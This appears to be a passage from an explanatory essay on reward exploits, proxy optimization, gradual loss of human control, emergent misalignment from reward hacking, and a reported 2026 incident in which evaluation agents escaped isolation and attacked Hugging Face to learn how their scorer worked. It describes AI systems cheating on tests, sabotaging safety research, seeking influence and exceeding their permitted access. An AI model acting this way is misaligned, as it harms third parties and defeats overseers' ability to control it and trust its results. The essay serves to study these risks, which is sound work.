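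In the comparison so far, the exploit is more likely to escape notice because its divergence is smaller than the drift's. With the same divergence as the drift, 0.5 nats, the exploit could appear in about 5% of answers, and only about one in 200 samples of 100 answers would then contain no instance of it.

KL divergence is also the average evidence per answer, in nats, about which model wrote the answers, for someone who knows both distributions. One hundred answers provide about 50 nats of evidence for the drift and about 8 for the exploit in 1% of answers. The evidence for the drift is spread across all the answers, while almost all the evidence for the exploit comes from the few that contain it, each worth about 9.2 nats. So a statistical test designed for the right features detects the drift more easily, but a person reading answers without looking for a particular feature is more likely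 to notice the exploit.

### Qualities that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes and a machine that maximizes a proxy based on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimization settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

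The final state isn't always bad for the person, since the omitted attributes may matter little or have a tolerable minimum. A second theorem shows that the loss can be as large as we like if any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the machine raises revenue and engagement equally, and diversity and well-being fall equally, the utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as diversity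 and well-being approach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, although no single step is an exploit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when small steps are safe. If the machine keeps the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Sufficiently small steps then raise true utility, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. In the example, the proxy should include revenue and engagement until all four attributes equal 5, when the person should stop. This supports gradual change, but only if the person notices changes in diversity and well-being in time.

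The model probably exaggerates the conflict between attributes. In the model, once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute always means lowering another. In practice, making an explanation clearer can also make it easier to check for mistakes. If the attributes the proxy omits tend to improve along with the ones it measures, optimizing the proxy can improve both.

### Gradual loss of control

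In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways AI could go badly wrong. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than ones that are hard to measure, such as making people safer. People notice the problems and improve the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. Christiano thinks there may be no definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

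This gradual decline across society can consist of many separate exploits, each of which might look severe to someone who saw it clearly. In Christiano's account, companies eventually increase profits through manipulation and theft, and law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them.

In Christiano's second scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while that helps them gain influence, then fail together in a crisis that people can't recover from. He expects the two scenarios to interact and sees no clear boundary between them. Gradual failure can create the conditions for sudden failure, so his essay doesn't support treating gradual failure as the safe alternative.

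*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that gradual change alone could permanently deprive people of influence over society. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, both influences weaken. Governments funded by oil revenue rather than taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be too.

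The changes can reinforce each other, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen while every AI system does what its specification requires. Better reward models would therefore not be enough to prevent it. The argument doesn't require any reward errors, so it doesn't depend on whether they are light-tailed.

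To detect such a change, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, among other measures. This is like choosing in advance which features to add up in the test for drift. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside standard for judging how well they serve people.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a chain of plausible mechanisms but do not measure a decline already under way. They note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption could give institutions time to respond, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put companies and states that slow down at a disadvantage.

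### When an exploit changes other behaviour

The argument that exploits are less dangerous also depends on exploits staying narrow. Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, suggests that they don't always. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit coding environments also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

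Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and instructions that hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time. They also became more likely to misbehave in scenarios unrelated to coding, such as one where the model could frame a colleague for a legal violation. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

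How a model understands the exploit seems to matter. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as those that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach models that cheating was acceptable before they learned to cheat, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as a way for developers to find flaws. These models approved of cheating, but after learning to cheat they became more misaligned than models without this preparation. The benefit of permissive instructions is also uncertain, because another replication cited by Jose and Stastny found no measurable improvement.

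The exploit in this experiment was narrow, but the models cheated nearly every time after receiving hints about how to do it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model used an exploit in 1% of its answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, question how general emergent misalignment is. They trained 12 open models to write insecure code, which is a different task from exploiting tests. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently across random seeds. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, and stopping before it appeared kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. Early stopping may work less well for reward hacking, since Jose and Stastny saw misalignment rise at about the same time as cheating. If larger models are more susceptible, the many negative results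 from smaller ones are less reassuring about the most capable systems.

The spread to other behaviour is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied considerably between questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) relates the variation to how close a prompt is to the training data in the model's internal representations. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that learned reward hacking carried over to more realistic coding tasks, but leaves open whether it extends beyond code. Measured rates can change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

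*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation, reporting that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data affected the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Removing those directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. If this holds more widely, bad training spread over many areas could do more harm than the same total amount in one.

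Removing an exploit from the training environment doesn't necessarily undo what the model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) further trained a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but still gave many when the instructions resembled its original coding task. Developers could also look for harmful training data by checking how examples push the model's parameters, even when each example appears to concern only code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that insecure-code examples push the parameters in directions more similar to those of broadly misaligned answers than matched secure-code examples do.

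### A severe exploit aimed at a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with help from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

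Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by accident, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

The possible gain in score was small compared with the harm, since the most an agent could gain was a pass on its task. Capping a reward limits how much an exploit can add to the score, but it doesn't limit what a system may do to get that reward. Harm can therefore be heavy-tailed even when the reward is light-tailed or bounded.

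The incident also violates the sampling calculation's assumption that answers are independent. The agents shared discoveries, so hundreds could quickly adopt one agent's idea. The communication began on July 8 and the attack on July 11. A random sample of runs from before July 8, however large, could have missed the coordination.

This is one case, and METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators' data omitted a small part of the relevant activity, and there was so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The report therefore can't establish whether a particular reward during training caused the behaviour, or how often exploits become this severe.

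The attack was at least recognizable as a failure, which gives developers a reason to act. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. In 2019, Christiano wrote that if developers become good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to prompt a stronger response before a catastrophe.
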